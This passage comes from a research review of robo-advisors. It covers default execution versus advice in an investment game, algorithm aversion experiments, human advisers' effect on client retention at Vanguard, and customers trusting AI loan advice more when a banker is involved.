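| Held only asset A in week 10 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Visited the game's website in week 10 | 35.9% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| Share of money in asset D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Hedged by holding B and C about equally | 22% | 48% | 95% |
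| Average loss compared with the benchmark | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Offering people a robo-advisor did not make them more likely to join. This is a weak test of whether such services draw people into real markets, because joining the game required only time.

Lambrecht and colleagues treat a portfolio held entirely in asset A as the closest thing to leaving the market. Excluding 11 players who went bankrupt, 97 of the 251 people investing alone had such a portfolio by week 10, compared with 60 of the 238 who received advice and one of the 242 with default execution. Part of the difference arises because money in the first two groups started in A and stayed there if the player did nothing, while players with default execution had to override the algorithm to hold only A.

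Holding only A was also a small mistake for most people. By a rough calculation, a player with a γ of 2 who held only A for all ten weeks would have been about 80 pence worse off than with the benchmark, which kept at least 89% in A.

That calculation uses the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person would value as much as a given gamble. The researchers worked out a certainty equivalent for each £1 in each week's portfolio, multiplied the ten figures together, and did the same for the benchmark:

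loss = £50 × (product for the benchmark − product for the actual portfolio)

People with default execution lost £7.45 less on average than people investing alone. Advice accounts for £4.63 (62%) of that difference, and default execution accounts for the other £2.82.

If holding only cash cost most players so little, people investing alone probably lost much of the £10 by taking far more risk than their lottery choices implied. Whether that was a mistake depends on how well the lottery measured their preferences. Someone might choose the safe 95 pence and still want to gamble with £50 that she will probably never receive, even though the calculation counts that gamble as an error.

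Buying asset D is an error at any level of risk aversion. Advice alone reduced this error nearly as much as default execution did, and the two robo groups did not differ significantly. Default execution made a much larger difference to rebalancing, which requires a player to act week after week, whereas avoiding D only requires her not to buy it. A rebalance was in the right direction if the new portfolio had a higher certainty equivalent than the one left over from the previous week. Players who received only advice rebalanced in the right direction less than half the time.

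Leaving players in control was therefore costly in this game, whereas it cost the French savers only about 0.05% a year. The assets largely explain the difference, because a holding that can nearly triple or lose 90% in a week moves a neglected portfolio away from its target mix much faster than ordinary funds do.

### How often people overrode the default

*On the benefits of robo-advice in financial markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2023), an earlier draft, has the clearest figures on overrides. In it, a player counts as following the algorithm if the amount in every asset was within 10% of the recommendation.

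| Followed the recommendation | Advice only | Default execution |
|---|---|---|
| In all weeks | 25% | 82% |
| In weeks when the player visited the website | 44% | 71% |

Players overrode the default in about 18% of all weeks and in 29% of the weeks when they visited. In the final week, about two-thirds of the visitors with default execution only checked their portfolios or confirmed what the algorithm had done.

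The recommendation was by construction the best possible portfolio on the researchers' measure, so on that measure an override could only hurt. Overrides account for the whole £2.55 loss under default execution. An override might have helped a player whose true preferences the lottery had measured wrongly, but many overrides are hard to defend on those grounds. In about 10% of weeks, players replaced the algorithm's portfolio with one worse than not rebalancing at all. The algorithm never bought asset D, so every pound this group held in it came from an override. One player emailed the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and promised to keep overruling the bot until it agreed.

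Bad luck also led people to override. After a week with outcome 3, in which every risky asset loses money, players with default execution moved further from the recommendation, while those with advice only showed no clear change. According to the draft, players with default execution who had followed the algorithm into the loss were about 6 percentage points less likely to follow it the next week, but those who had overridden it and lost were about 22 points more likely to follow it. They seem to have turned away from whichever approach had just failed, although the draws were random and a loss was not evidence about the quality of either.

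### Why a default works when the advice is the same

Both robo groups received the same recommendations, so the content of the advice cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Research on defaults offers three main explanations for why people stick with them. People put off decisions and leave things as they are (inertia), making and entering a different choice takes effort, and people take the default as a sign of what the person who set it thinks they should do (implied endorsement).

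*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from earlier research. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. The effects varied widely, and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as an endorsement or as the status quo.

Effort can be mental as well as physical. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly enrolled some employees in Afghanistan in a savings account linked to their salaries. Default enrollment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. They attribute this largely to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans and to present bias, which leads people to give today's hassle more weight than later benefits.

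Lambrecht and colleagues can separate the effect of advice from the additional effect of default execution, but they cannot fully determine how much each of the three causes contributed to that additional effect. Players who received only advice had to type in their allocation every week, even if they agreed with the algorithm, while the others could confirm the algorithm's allocation or do nothing. Inertia and the effort saved would therefore both make players with default execution more likely to follow the algorithm.

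If the default worked only because people forgot to log in, the gap should disappear among players who visited the website. It shrinks from 57 points to 27, so forgetting probably explains much of the gap but not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because players chose when to visit, and those with default execution had a particular reason to visit when they wanted to override it. The remaining 27 points could reflect either the typing or a stronger sense of endorsement. A fourth group that received advice with a one-click button, like the Indian broker's, would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

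Endorsement may still be a cause, even though both groups already had an explicit recommendation, because a default can apparently persuade people more than advice does. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Communicating Through Defaults*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice.

It is also unclear how long the advantage would last. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found that automatic enrollment in workplace pensions raised saving considerably after 12 months but only modestly after 36, evidently because many employees who were not enrolled automatically had caught up by then. People who invest alone might also learn to rebalance. Unlike automatic enrollment, though, a robo-advisor applies its default again whenever the portfolio drifts.

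### What a bad default would do

Every recommendation in the experiment was optimal under the researchers' assumptions, so the results show only that default execution is better when the algorithm is right. If players had followed bad recommendations as often as they followed these, the bad recommendations would have determined their holdings in 82% of weeks under default execution and in 25% with advice only.

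People might notice a bad recommendation and override it more often, but the players' enthusiasm for asset D suggests their overrides would be an unreliable safeguard. A simple test would be to give randomly chosen players a recommendation that is too risky, or that includes asset D, and compare how much of it reaches their portfolios under the two arrangements.

Workplace pensions show that people stick with unsuitable defaults too. *For Better or For Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) studied three American firms that automatically enrolled employees at a savings rate of 2% or 3% and put the money in a very conservative fund. Few employees would have chosen so low a rate when planning for retirement, but about 80% of participants initially accepted both the rate and the fund, and half still had both after three years.

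People become more skeptical when they know that the person setting the default has other interests. In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2015), participants guessed whether a set of nine cards contained more red or black ones. Each had a clue and saw a default set by someone with a separate clue. They accepted the default 90% of the time when that person's interests matched theirs, 74% when they partly matched and 58% when they conflicted. With two options, 58% is not far above what one would expect from people who ignored the default. Even so, participants with moderately good clues followed defaults too often when interests conflicted, and earned less as a result. Participants also knew exactly what the other person stood to gain, which a robo-advisor's clients often do not.

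A faulty client questionnaire can make a default go wrong even without a conflict of interest. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,141 users of a Chinese robo-advisor. Half saw the answers to its risk questions in the usual order, with the most cautious first, and half saw them reversed. People tend to pick answers near the top of a list, so the reversal raised the share of users in the highest risk category from 48% to 57%. Among the 1,746 users who bought the service's recommended investments, it also raised the average amount in the most aggressive strategy by 3,280 yuan. The average total purchase was 27,840 yuan.

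This service asks users to approve its trades. Yan and colleagues expect the distortion to be larger where the algorithm trades automatically, which is plausible but untested. Their trial suggests that requiring approval offers some protection. Users who saw the reversed list were 2.5 points less likely to buy any recommended investment, probably because some of them considered the riskier strategy and rejected it. Under default execution, the algorithm would have bought it for them unless they intervened.

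## Laboratory tests of trust in automated advisers

Some players in the ten-week game turned away from the algorithm after an unlucky week. Psychologists had already described a stronger version of this reaction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 with experiments in which people could tie their pay to a person's or an algorithm's forecasts of outcomes such as business students' performance. According to *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people often abandoned the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it made no more than the person did. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output slightly. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) tested this partial remedy on investors in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*.

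In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that their participants preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from people. The researchers called this preference algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion.

Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Logg and her colleagues tested people who had not yet seen the algorithm perform, while the aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared only after people had seen it perform. In some experiments people also choose between an algorithm and an expert, and in others between an algorithm and their own judgment, which they may overrate. Trust is hard for any investment adviser to keep, because good decisions often lose money and look like mistakes to clients.

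### Choosing between two fund managers

An experiment at the University of Mannheim, which Antoniou describes as the first in economics to study algorithm aversion with real payments, compared an algorithm with a human fund manager. The 114 participants were 23 years old on average. In each of 12 sessions, the person with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others chose ten times whether this person or the algorithm would invest for them in the next six rounds.

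In every round, both managers picked either a bond that paid €3 or a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was good or bad for all six rounds, and nobody knew which. A good stock paid €5 with a probability of 70% and a bad one with a probability of 30%, so their expected payoffs were

good stock: 0.7 × €5 + 0.3 × €1 = €3.80

bad stock: 0.3 × €5 + 0.7 × €1 = €2.20

The algorithm bought whichever asset had earned more so far in those six rounds. This was the best available strategy, but even someone who knew the stock's type would have picked the lower-paying asset 30% of the time. Participants watched both managers make such errors throughout the session.

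When the human manager and the algorithm charged the same fee, 56% of participants chose the algorithm at the start, 44% halfway through and 63% at the end. The algorithm earned an average of €0.58 more than the human per block of six rounds, and participants gradually noticed. Their reaction to the algorithm's errors did not differ significantly from their reaction to the human's.

Fees mattered much more than who did the investing. At the start, only 13% of participants chose the human when the human cost €1 more, and only 15% chose the algorithm when the algorithm cost €1 more. A typical block paid about €19, so few people would give up 5% of their payoff to get the investor they preferred.

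Participants cared about returns but judged them poorly. The researchers divided each manager's results into skill, the expected payoff of the decisions, and luck, the rest. Participants responded strongly to luck in the previous block but not detectably to skill, even though they had seen every decision. They also switched managers about twice as often as an ideal learner would have. An adviser with a lucky streak, human or automated, could have won clients from a better one.

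### Beliefs about algorithms and distaste for them

A person may avoid an algorithm because she believes it performs worse or because she dislikes relying on one, however well it performs. A good track record can correct the belief but not the dislike. Antoniou proposes a way to tell them apart:

aversion = (p ÷ (p + s)) × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (distaste for algorithms − distaste for humans)

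Here p is the precision of what the person expected before seeing the work, and s is the precision of the evidence she sees. Suppose she believes that humans are better by 2 points and has an extra distaste for algorithms of 0.5. If her expectations and the evidence are equally precise, her aversion is ½ × 2 + 0.5, or 1.5. If the evidence is nine times as precise, her aversion drops to 0.7. With perfect evidence, only the distaste of 0.5 remains. The part of a person's aversion that shrinks as evidence improves therefore comes from beliefs, and the rest comes from taste.

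Antoniou asked 349 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each correct judgment. Some participants were told that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and others were told nothing about the source. The answers were the same for all three groups. One set of questions had clear mathematical solutions, and the other required judgment about policy, where the evidence is less precise.

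The label made little difference on either set of questions. Each participant's score was the number of answers they called correct minus the number they called incorrect, so it ranged from −5 to 5. Answers labelled as coming from "economists" scored 0.26 points higher than those labelled as coming from "chatbots" on the judgment questions and 0.12 points lower on the mathematical ones, but neither difference was significant. Because the experiment found no significant aversion to chatbots, it could not show what causes such aversion.

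The study could also have missed a modest effect, since Antoniou estimates it had only about a 52% chance of detecting one. Its participants could read each answer and think it through, which a client usually can't do with a portfolio recommendation. The fees in Mannheim are better evidence against a strong distaste for algorithms in investing, because participants there had to give up money to avoid an algorithm.

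### The price of letting people override

Unlike the Mannheim participants, people in Gaudeul and Giannetti's experiment at the University of Pisa in the summer of 2020 could choose to invest for themselves. The 409 participants, mainly students, traded three imaginary stocks three times a day for three weeks. They spent one week trading alone and one week with an algorithm that handled every second trading period, in random order. For the third week they chose between the two, and most chose to trade alone.

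Each stock was in a good or a bad state and had an 80% chance of staying in it from one period to the next. Prices rose with a probability of 70% in the good state and 30% in the bad one. A stock that starts with even odds and then rises has a 70% chance of having been in the good state. Its chance of being in the good state in the next period is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If it then falls, the chance that it is in the good state becomes

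(0.3 × 0.62) ÷ (0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.38) = 41%

and the best decision is to sell. In this market, then, people should usually keep stocks that have just risen and sell those that have just fallen, which is the reverse of the disposition effect.

The researchers tested an active algorithm that followed this rule and a passive one that only blocked trading. Each came in a fixed version and one that participants could override. The table shows the disposition effect on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with people who traded alone in the first week. The last column is the improvement multiplied by the adoption rate, a rough measure of how much each version would help the average person offered it.

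| Version | Reduction in disposition effect | Adopted it for week 3 | Reduction × adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, fixed | 0.41 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Active, with override | 0.22 | 43% | 0.09 |
| Passive, fixed | 0.10 | 27% | 0.03 |
| Passive, with override | 0.11 | 37% | 0.04 |

Gaudeul and Giannetti conclude that designers may have to sacrifice some performance to get people to use an algorithm. The option to override attracted users, especially among those who had tried the algorithm most recently. In that group, it raised adoption of the active version from 41% to 50%. But participants overrode 22% of the active algorithm's decisions, which eliminated nearly half of its benefit. They overrode only 12% of the passive algorithm's decisions, although those were the ones worth overriding.

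On these figures, the fixed active version would do the most good, even though slightly fewer people would choose it. The calculation assumes that people who choose an algorithm benefit as much as people who had to use it. Those who choose it might override it less, which would narrow the gap. The result also depends on the algorithm having been designed to be right. If its rule had been wrong, overriding it would have protected people.

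The researchers had expected the passive algorithm to be more popular, despite its weaker strategy, because it clashed less with people's habits. Participants preferred the active one.

Only 37% of participants adopted any algorithm, and their own luck in trading strongly influenced that choice. Among the quarter who had done worst when trading alone, 46% adopted one, compared with 31% of the quarter who had done best. Their trading results were a poor measure of ability, because even the optimal rule made the right call only 54.8% of the time, against 50% for doing nothing. The algorithm made about 30 decisions in a week, so by a rough calculation chance alone would typically move its success rate by about 9 percentage points, nearly twice its true advantage.

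People with a stronger disposition effect were somewhat less likely to adopt an algorithm, though they had the most to gain. INFORMS reports the same mismatch in peer-to-peer lending, where the investors who could benefit most from a robo-advisor were not using one.

### Giving the adviser a name and a face

Many companies give their software a name, a picture and a conversational manner, apparently to make it easier to trust. In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2023) tested whether this helps people invest. Participants traded six imaginary assets over ten rounds. Some assets were more likely to rise than others, so the best strategy was to hold the one with the highest price. The robo-advisor always recommended that strategy.

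In the first experiment, 96 people could chat with an adviser called Charles and 97 had no adviser. Access to Charles lowered the disposition effect from 0.06 to −0.07. Most of the change came from a greater willingness to sell at a loss. Participants with the adviser realized 23% of their losses, compared with 14% for the others. This is stronger evidence than the Indian broker's records because access was assigned at random. As in India, though, some of the improvement may simply reflect participants following the advice.

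The second experiment compared Charles with a plain button that produced the same recommendations. Half of the 388 participants had to ask for advice, and the other half received it automatically every round.

| Outcome | Charles, on request | Button, on request | Charles, automatic | Plain, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice per person | 3.1 | 5.5 | – | – |
| Never asked for advice | 30% | 13% | – | – |
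| Disposition effect | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Average payment | €12.29 | €12.24 | €12.32 | €12.40 |

The humanlike design discouraged people from asking for advice. It also seems to have weakened the adviser's influence on the disposition effect, but the evidence is borderline, and payments hardly differed. When advice arrived automatically, the design made no clear difference.

Back and colleagues suggest that asking a humanlike adviser for help feels more like admitting incompetence or giving up independence. A simpler explanation is that people had to type a message to ask Charles for advice, while the other group only had to click a button. The researchers doubt this because the two groups made similar numbers of requests once small talk and other questions are included. But someone who enjoys asking Charles a few questions may still not want to type a request for advice in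 all ten rounds. Testing a version of Charles with a button would have been a better check.

All of this advice was good. If it were bad, a design that discourages people from asking for it would protect them, but its other effects could do harm. *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2021) describes an earlier comparison with 259 participants, in which the group with Charles again asked for advice less often than the group with the button (3.2 times against 4.7). But those who did ask Charles were more likely to follow the advice, and people in the Charles group felt slightly less responsible for their results.

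When people have to request advice, asking Charles less often would reduce the harm from bad advice, while any extra persuasiveness would increase it. Participants pressed the button about 1.5 times as often as they asked Charles, so Charles would have needed to be about 1.5 times as persuasive per request to do the same harm. If a service sends advice unprompted, asking less often no longer protects people, but any extra persuasiveness and the weaker sense of responsibility would remain. The size of the extra persuasiveness is uncertain because Charles had no visible advantage in the later experiment when advice was automatic. Nobody in these experiments received bad advice, so the harm itself is untested.

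### Trust in words and in money

A provider could also try to earn trust by proving that its software works. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases that someone tries. For a robo-advisor, the property might be

for every client x: if x is risk-averse, then the portfolio recommended to x is low-risk

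Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much an adviser should invest for them. Each group had one of four advisers: a robo-advisor with no quality assurance, a robo-advisor with a certificate from the inspection company TÜV, a robo-advisor with a formal proof, or a certified human.

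| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum | Median sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the sums entrusted differed significantly among the three robo-advisors. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median for the verified one and speculate that a proof may affect behavior without people noticing. The simpler explanation is chance, combined with people's habit of choosing round numbers. The descriptions may also have weakened any effect, because each stated what its certificate or proof did not guarantee. People did entrust significantly more to the human, by about €5,600 on average.

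Participants then learned that their adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This had a large effect on trust, even though the message attributed the result partly to the market. Participants gave the result far more weight than a proof that the software respects a client's preferences, although the proof is much better evidence of the software's quality than one investment result. The Mannheim participants similarly rewarded luck.

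Stated trust predicted the sums participants named moderately well, explaining 24% of the variation. The sums had a standard deviation of about €31,000, and knowing how much someone trusted the adviser would reduce the typical error in guessing her sum only to about €27,000. Even this may overstate how well trust predicts the sums, because participants seem to have rated their trust just after naming a sum, and someone who has just committed €80,000 has a reason to say she trusts the adviser. The money was also imaginary, so the study compared stated trust with what people said they would commit, rather than with real financial decisions.

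The link was weaker where participants had money at stake. In Antoniou's experiment, people who said they trusted algorithms more rated the chatbots' answers more favorably, but their stated trust explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings. A second measure, which averaged their trust in algorithms across six tasks, was not significantly related to their ratings.

In a survey of German adults by the Mannheim researchers, 48% of the 596 respondents who had heard of investment algorithms said they would choose one over a human fund manager to manage €20,000, but only 7% used a robo-advisor. The others may still have answered sincerely, because the question offered only two options, while real investors can also go to a bank adviser, as 37% did, or leave their money where it is. A company or regulator that measured trust with such a question would badly overestimate how many people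 rely on these services.

Most of the experiments with real payments used students, who may be unusually open to algorithms. In the German survey, 60% of respondents aged 18 to 24 chose the algorithm, compared with 46% of those aged 55 and over. Students also have little experience of losing savings. The results are therefore a weaker guide to how the typical Vanguard client in her sixties would behave. Comparisons between adviser designs are affected less, because each design was tested on the same kind of participant.

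The small stakes are a more serious limitation. Average payments were about £3 in Antoniou's experiment and between about €7.50 and €18 in the student experiments, and nobody could lose their own money. Tausch and colleagues cite research by Ashoori and Weisz in which people mostly accepted AI for low-stakes decisions but grew more skeptical as the stakes rose. The lack of aversion found in Mannheim may therefore not extend to retirement accounts, where a client can lose more than several months' earnings in a bad year.

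## Human advisers working alongside the algorithm

Vanguard's hybrid service manages people's retirement savings. An algorithm runs every portfolio, and clients with larger accounts also have their own human adviser. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* that some advisers were much better than others at keeping clients in the service, but that advisers had almost no effect on the portfolios. At a German savings bank, customers followed an AI's investment advice more often when a banker had the final say over it, even though the banker did not make the advice more accurate.

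### Advisers assigned by workload

The Vanguard data cover about 55,000 clients from 2014 to 2018. The median client had about $479,000 in the service. New clients had their first call with whichever adviser was free and had room for another client. Vanguard did not try to match clients with suitable advisers, so the assignment was close to random.

Greig and colleagues ranked the advisers by the share of their clients who stayed, then split them at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups. A client who quits lowers her adviser's score, which would create a link between the score and quitting even if advisers made no difference. To avoid this, the researchers calculated the adviser's score separately for each client, using only the adviser's other clients.

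The two groups of clients had similar wealth, portfolios and returns before they joined. Clients of high-retention advisers were about a year younger, and adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results. Which adviser a client had explained almost none of the variation in clients' returns, whereas in the Canadian study the adviser strongly influenced how much risk a client took.

Because every client in the comparison had an adviser, the study measures the difference between two kinds of adviser. It cannot show how many clients would have left a service with no human advisers.

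### Three reasons to leave an algorithm

An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), models why clients quit and divides algorithm aversion into three parts. The first is clients' continuing discomfort with having an algorithm run their money, and the second is pessimism about its returns. These correspond to the distaste and the beliefs that Antoniou tried to tell apart. The third is uncertainty about how good the algorithm is, which makes clients change their minds quickly after a bad result.

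In the model, the client revises her estimate of the algorithm after each return:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (return − old estimate)

weight = precision of the return ÷ (precision of the old estimate + precision of the return)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so the client is confident in a precise estimate. Returns here are relative to what she could have earned without the service.

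Suppose a return is 10 points lower than she expected. If her old estimate is four times as precise as the return, the weight is 0.2 and she lowers her estimate by 2 points. If the return is instead four times as precise as her estimate, the weight is 0.8 and she lowers it by 8 points.

In the simplest version of the model, she quits when

discomfort − (1 − weight) × old estimate − weight × return + chance influences ≥ 0

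where discomfort is the extra return she needs in order to put up with the service. Suppose she needs 1 point, expected 4 and got −6, and nothing else influences her. With a weight of 0.2 her new estimate is 2 points, which is still enough, and she stays. With a weight of 0.8 it is −4 points and she quits. An adviser could have kept her by easing her discomfort, by raising her expectations at the start or by making her more confident in them.

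Each return also makes her estimate more precise, so later returns count for less. A weight that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.44 for the second return and 0.31 for the third. Longer-standing clients should therefore react less to a bad month. In the draft, among clients of low-retention advisers, a fall in the market raised the monthly chance of quitting by 0.22 percentage points for newer clients and by an insignificant 0.04 points for longer-standing ones. This fits the learning model, but the same pattern would appear if the most nervous clients had already left.

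### Who quit, and when

Few clients left with either kind of adviser. After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of the others. At any given time, a client with a high-retention adviser was about 25% less likely to quit.

The difference was largest after bad results. The table shows the share of clients who quit in a month.

| Situation | Low-retention advisers | High-retention advisers |
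|---|---|---|
| Stock market rose in the previous month (2023 draft) | 0.37% | 0.28% |
| Stock market fell in the previous month (2023 draft) | 0.51% | 0.30% |
| Client's return positive in the previous month (2025) | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| Client's return negative in the previous month (2025) | 0.58% | 0.35% |
| Client's average return since joining positive (2025) | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Client's average return since joining negative (2025) | 0.62% | 0.43% |

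In the draft's figures, clients of high-retention advisers were 23% less likely to quit after the market had risen and 41% less likely after it had fallen. The draft's comparison of volatile and quiet months shows the same pattern.

According to the draft, a good adviser removes about 90% of clients' sensitivity to poor performance. This is true after a single bad month, when a good adviser's clients were barely more likely to leave, but not for clients who have lost money on average since joining. In the 2025 version, such losses raised the monthly quit rate by 0.10 percentage points under high-retention advisers and 0.18 under low-retention ones, so a good adviser removed less than half of the reaction. The draft's data end in March 2018 and include no fall close to the 34% drop of 2020, so we don't know how well the advisers would have kept their clients in a crash.

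### Informing clients or reassuring them

High-retention advisers spent an average of 133 minutes a year with their clients, against 115 for low-retention advisers. The additional time came from meetings that the advisers scheduled themselves, beyond the check-ins that the firm required. In falling markets, low-retention advisers spent more time with their clients than high-retention advisers did. Greig and colleagues interpret this as reassurance that came too late. That interpretation is reasonable, but nobody assigned the extra meetings at random, and advisers who schedule more of them may also be better listeners or clearer speakers.

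Some evidence suggests that the better advisers gave their clients information. Clients of low-retention advisers spent 467 minutes a year on the service's website, compared with 401 for clients of other advisers, perhaps because they were looking for explanations their adviser had not given them. When they quit, they more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach. They were also 50% more likely to stay at Vanguard as self-directed investors, so their complaint seems to have been about the service rather than the company. Clients who left high-retention advisers more often cited cost and performance.

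None of this shows that the information was accurate. A client might stay calm because her adviser explained how often a portfolio like hers loses money, or because he is likable and sounds sure of himself. Either would make her more confident, and in the model both lead to the same behavior. Greig and colleagues call the two interpretations "observationally equivalent" and don't try to choose between them. A survey could help by testing whether clients of high-retention advisers predict their likely losses more accurately than other clients do, which would mean the advisers had informed them, or are only more optimistic, which would mean the advisers had persuaded them.

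The 2025 version tries to separate confidence in the algorithm from the continuing benefit of being in the service, which includes relief from discomfort. It estimates that clients of high-retention advisers began with as much confidence as about 20 years of monthly returns would give them, compared with 12 years for other clients. By a rough calculation, one month's return 10 points below expectation would lower the first group's estimate by only 0.04 points and the second group's by 0.07. This helps explain why, in the model, about 90% of the advisers' value comes from the continuing benefit rather than from confidence. For clients of high-retention advisers, that benefit is worth as much as an extra return of 0.3% a year, which is roughly the service's fee.

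One reason to doubt this split is that Greig and colleagues assume every client starts with the same, correct expectation of returns. Their estimate therefore doesn't allow for clients who start out too pessimistic. If an adviser persuades a client to expect returns that are too high, the model probably counts most of the effect as a continuing benefit.

The draft used a different method to separate pessimism from discomfort, but the later estimates undermine it. The method relied on experienced clients, whose initial expectations should have faded as they saw more returns. High-retention advisers still reduced these clients' quitting in calm markets by 21%, almost as much as the 23% for all clients, so the draft attributed most of the effect to discomfort. But if clients start with as much confidence in their expectations as 12 to 20 years of returns would give them, those expectations would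 still carry about 75% to 83% of the weight after four years in the service.

The model also leaves out inertia. In it, every client decides each month whether to stay, so a client who never thinks about leaving counts as one who values the service highly. The continuing benefit is about 6% larger with a high-retention adviser, and that difference is worth 0.3% a year. The whole benefit would then have to be worth around 5% a year, or about $24,000 on the median account, even to clients of low-retention advisers. It is hard to believe that people value tax planning and a friendly voice that much. More likely, many of them stayed because staying required no action, as with any delegated management.

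Keeping clients also earns Vanguard fees whether or not staying is good for them. Many were probably right to stay, since Vanguard's portfolios were better diversified than their old ones, and advised clients earned more on average than self-directed ones in these years, even after the advisory fee. The lower quit rates of high-retention advisers were worth an estimated 0.26% of a client's assets to Vanguard in future fees, or about $1,250 on the median account. Vanguard supplied the data, and Greig works there.

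### A banker's name on the AI's advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares advice that involves a human adviser with advice that doesn't, which was not possible with the Vanguard data. The researchers worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. The network used seven facts about a loan, such as its size, its interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

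In the first stage, 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, once on their own and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. They earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time, so they were not just copying it. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the second stage, research assistants approached 137 customers in two branches in the autumn of 2021, and the analysis includes 130 of them. For each of ten past loans, customers had €100 that they could keep or invest. An investment returned up to €231 if the borrower had repaid the loan and nothing if the borrower had defaulted. At least one customer in ten received the actual proceeds of one decision. The customers decided on all ten loans alone, then received advice and decided again.

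The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first received the AI's advice. The second received the recommendation that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating, and learned that a banker had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The third received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

On four of the loans, the first two groups saw identical recommendations and risk ratings. Customers followed this advice 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% of the time when a banker had been involved. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of involving a banker at 15.5 percentage points across all ten loans, after adjusting for customers' age, attitude to risk and first decisions. In practice, this estimate also depends on the same four loans, because on the other six the advice changed along with its source.

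Mentioning the AI did little to reduce the banker's influence. Customers told only about a banker followed the advice about 5 percentage points more often than those told about both the banker and the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the sample is small, the true gap could be as large as 13 points, but hiding the AI would have given the bank no clear persuasive advantage.

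### What the extra trust earned

Yang and colleagues report that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by about 45%. This figure greatly overstates the gain in euros because their regression uses the logarithm of the payoff, which gives total losses far more weight than they have in euros. By a rough calculation, eight fewer total losses in every 100 decisions would produce the whole 45% but add only about €8 to an average payoff of €111.

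The gain also depended on which loans were compared. On all four loans with identical advice, the advice was right. It recommended two that borrowers repaid and warned against two that ended in default, so any customer who followed it more often was bound to do better.

Elsewhere the advice was less reliable. Both the AI and the bankers were wrong on three of the ten loans, and both warned against the one that would have turned €100 into €231. Across all three groups, the average payoff per decision was €115 before customers received advice and €111 afterward. After receiving advice, customers lost everything less often but also missed some of the best loans. Cautious customers may have welcomed that trade-off, but the results don't support a general claim that trusting this advice more made people richer.

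The banker's influence seemed stronger on loans that the advice rated as riskier. The banker raised adherence to the advice by 21.3 points on these loans and by 9.4 points on safer ones, though the increase for safer loans was not significant. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The result for riskier loans comes mainly from the two warnings, so it may show only that people take a warning more seriously when a banker gives it.

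### Comfort without a belief in better advice

Yang and colleagues argue that the banker made the advice more emotionally appealing without making customers think it was more accurate. The field experiment cannot establish this, partly because the descriptions of the advisers differed. Customers with a banker read that the banker's commission created no incentive to mislead them. Those with both a banker and the AI also read that the banker could be more accurate by combining expertise with the AI's information. Customers with the AI alone read about its success rate but received no assurance about anyone's incentives. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been a sensible response to what the bank told customers.

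A 2024 online experiment made the comparison fairer by showing all participants the same loans and advice and telling them that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The researchers recruited 100 German speakers and analyzed data from 87. Participants followed the advice 71% of the time when it came from a banker working with an AI and 65% of the time when it came from an AI alone. After adjustments, the effect was 7.1 percentage points, about half the effect at the bank. The two estimates are statistically compatible, but a smaller effect would be expected if the wording had contributed to the original result.

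Beliefs about accuracy do not seem to explain the remaining effect. Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that an AI would be right about 70% of the time and that a banker would be right less often. Controlling for their guesses about the AI and the banker-AI pair barely changed the effect.

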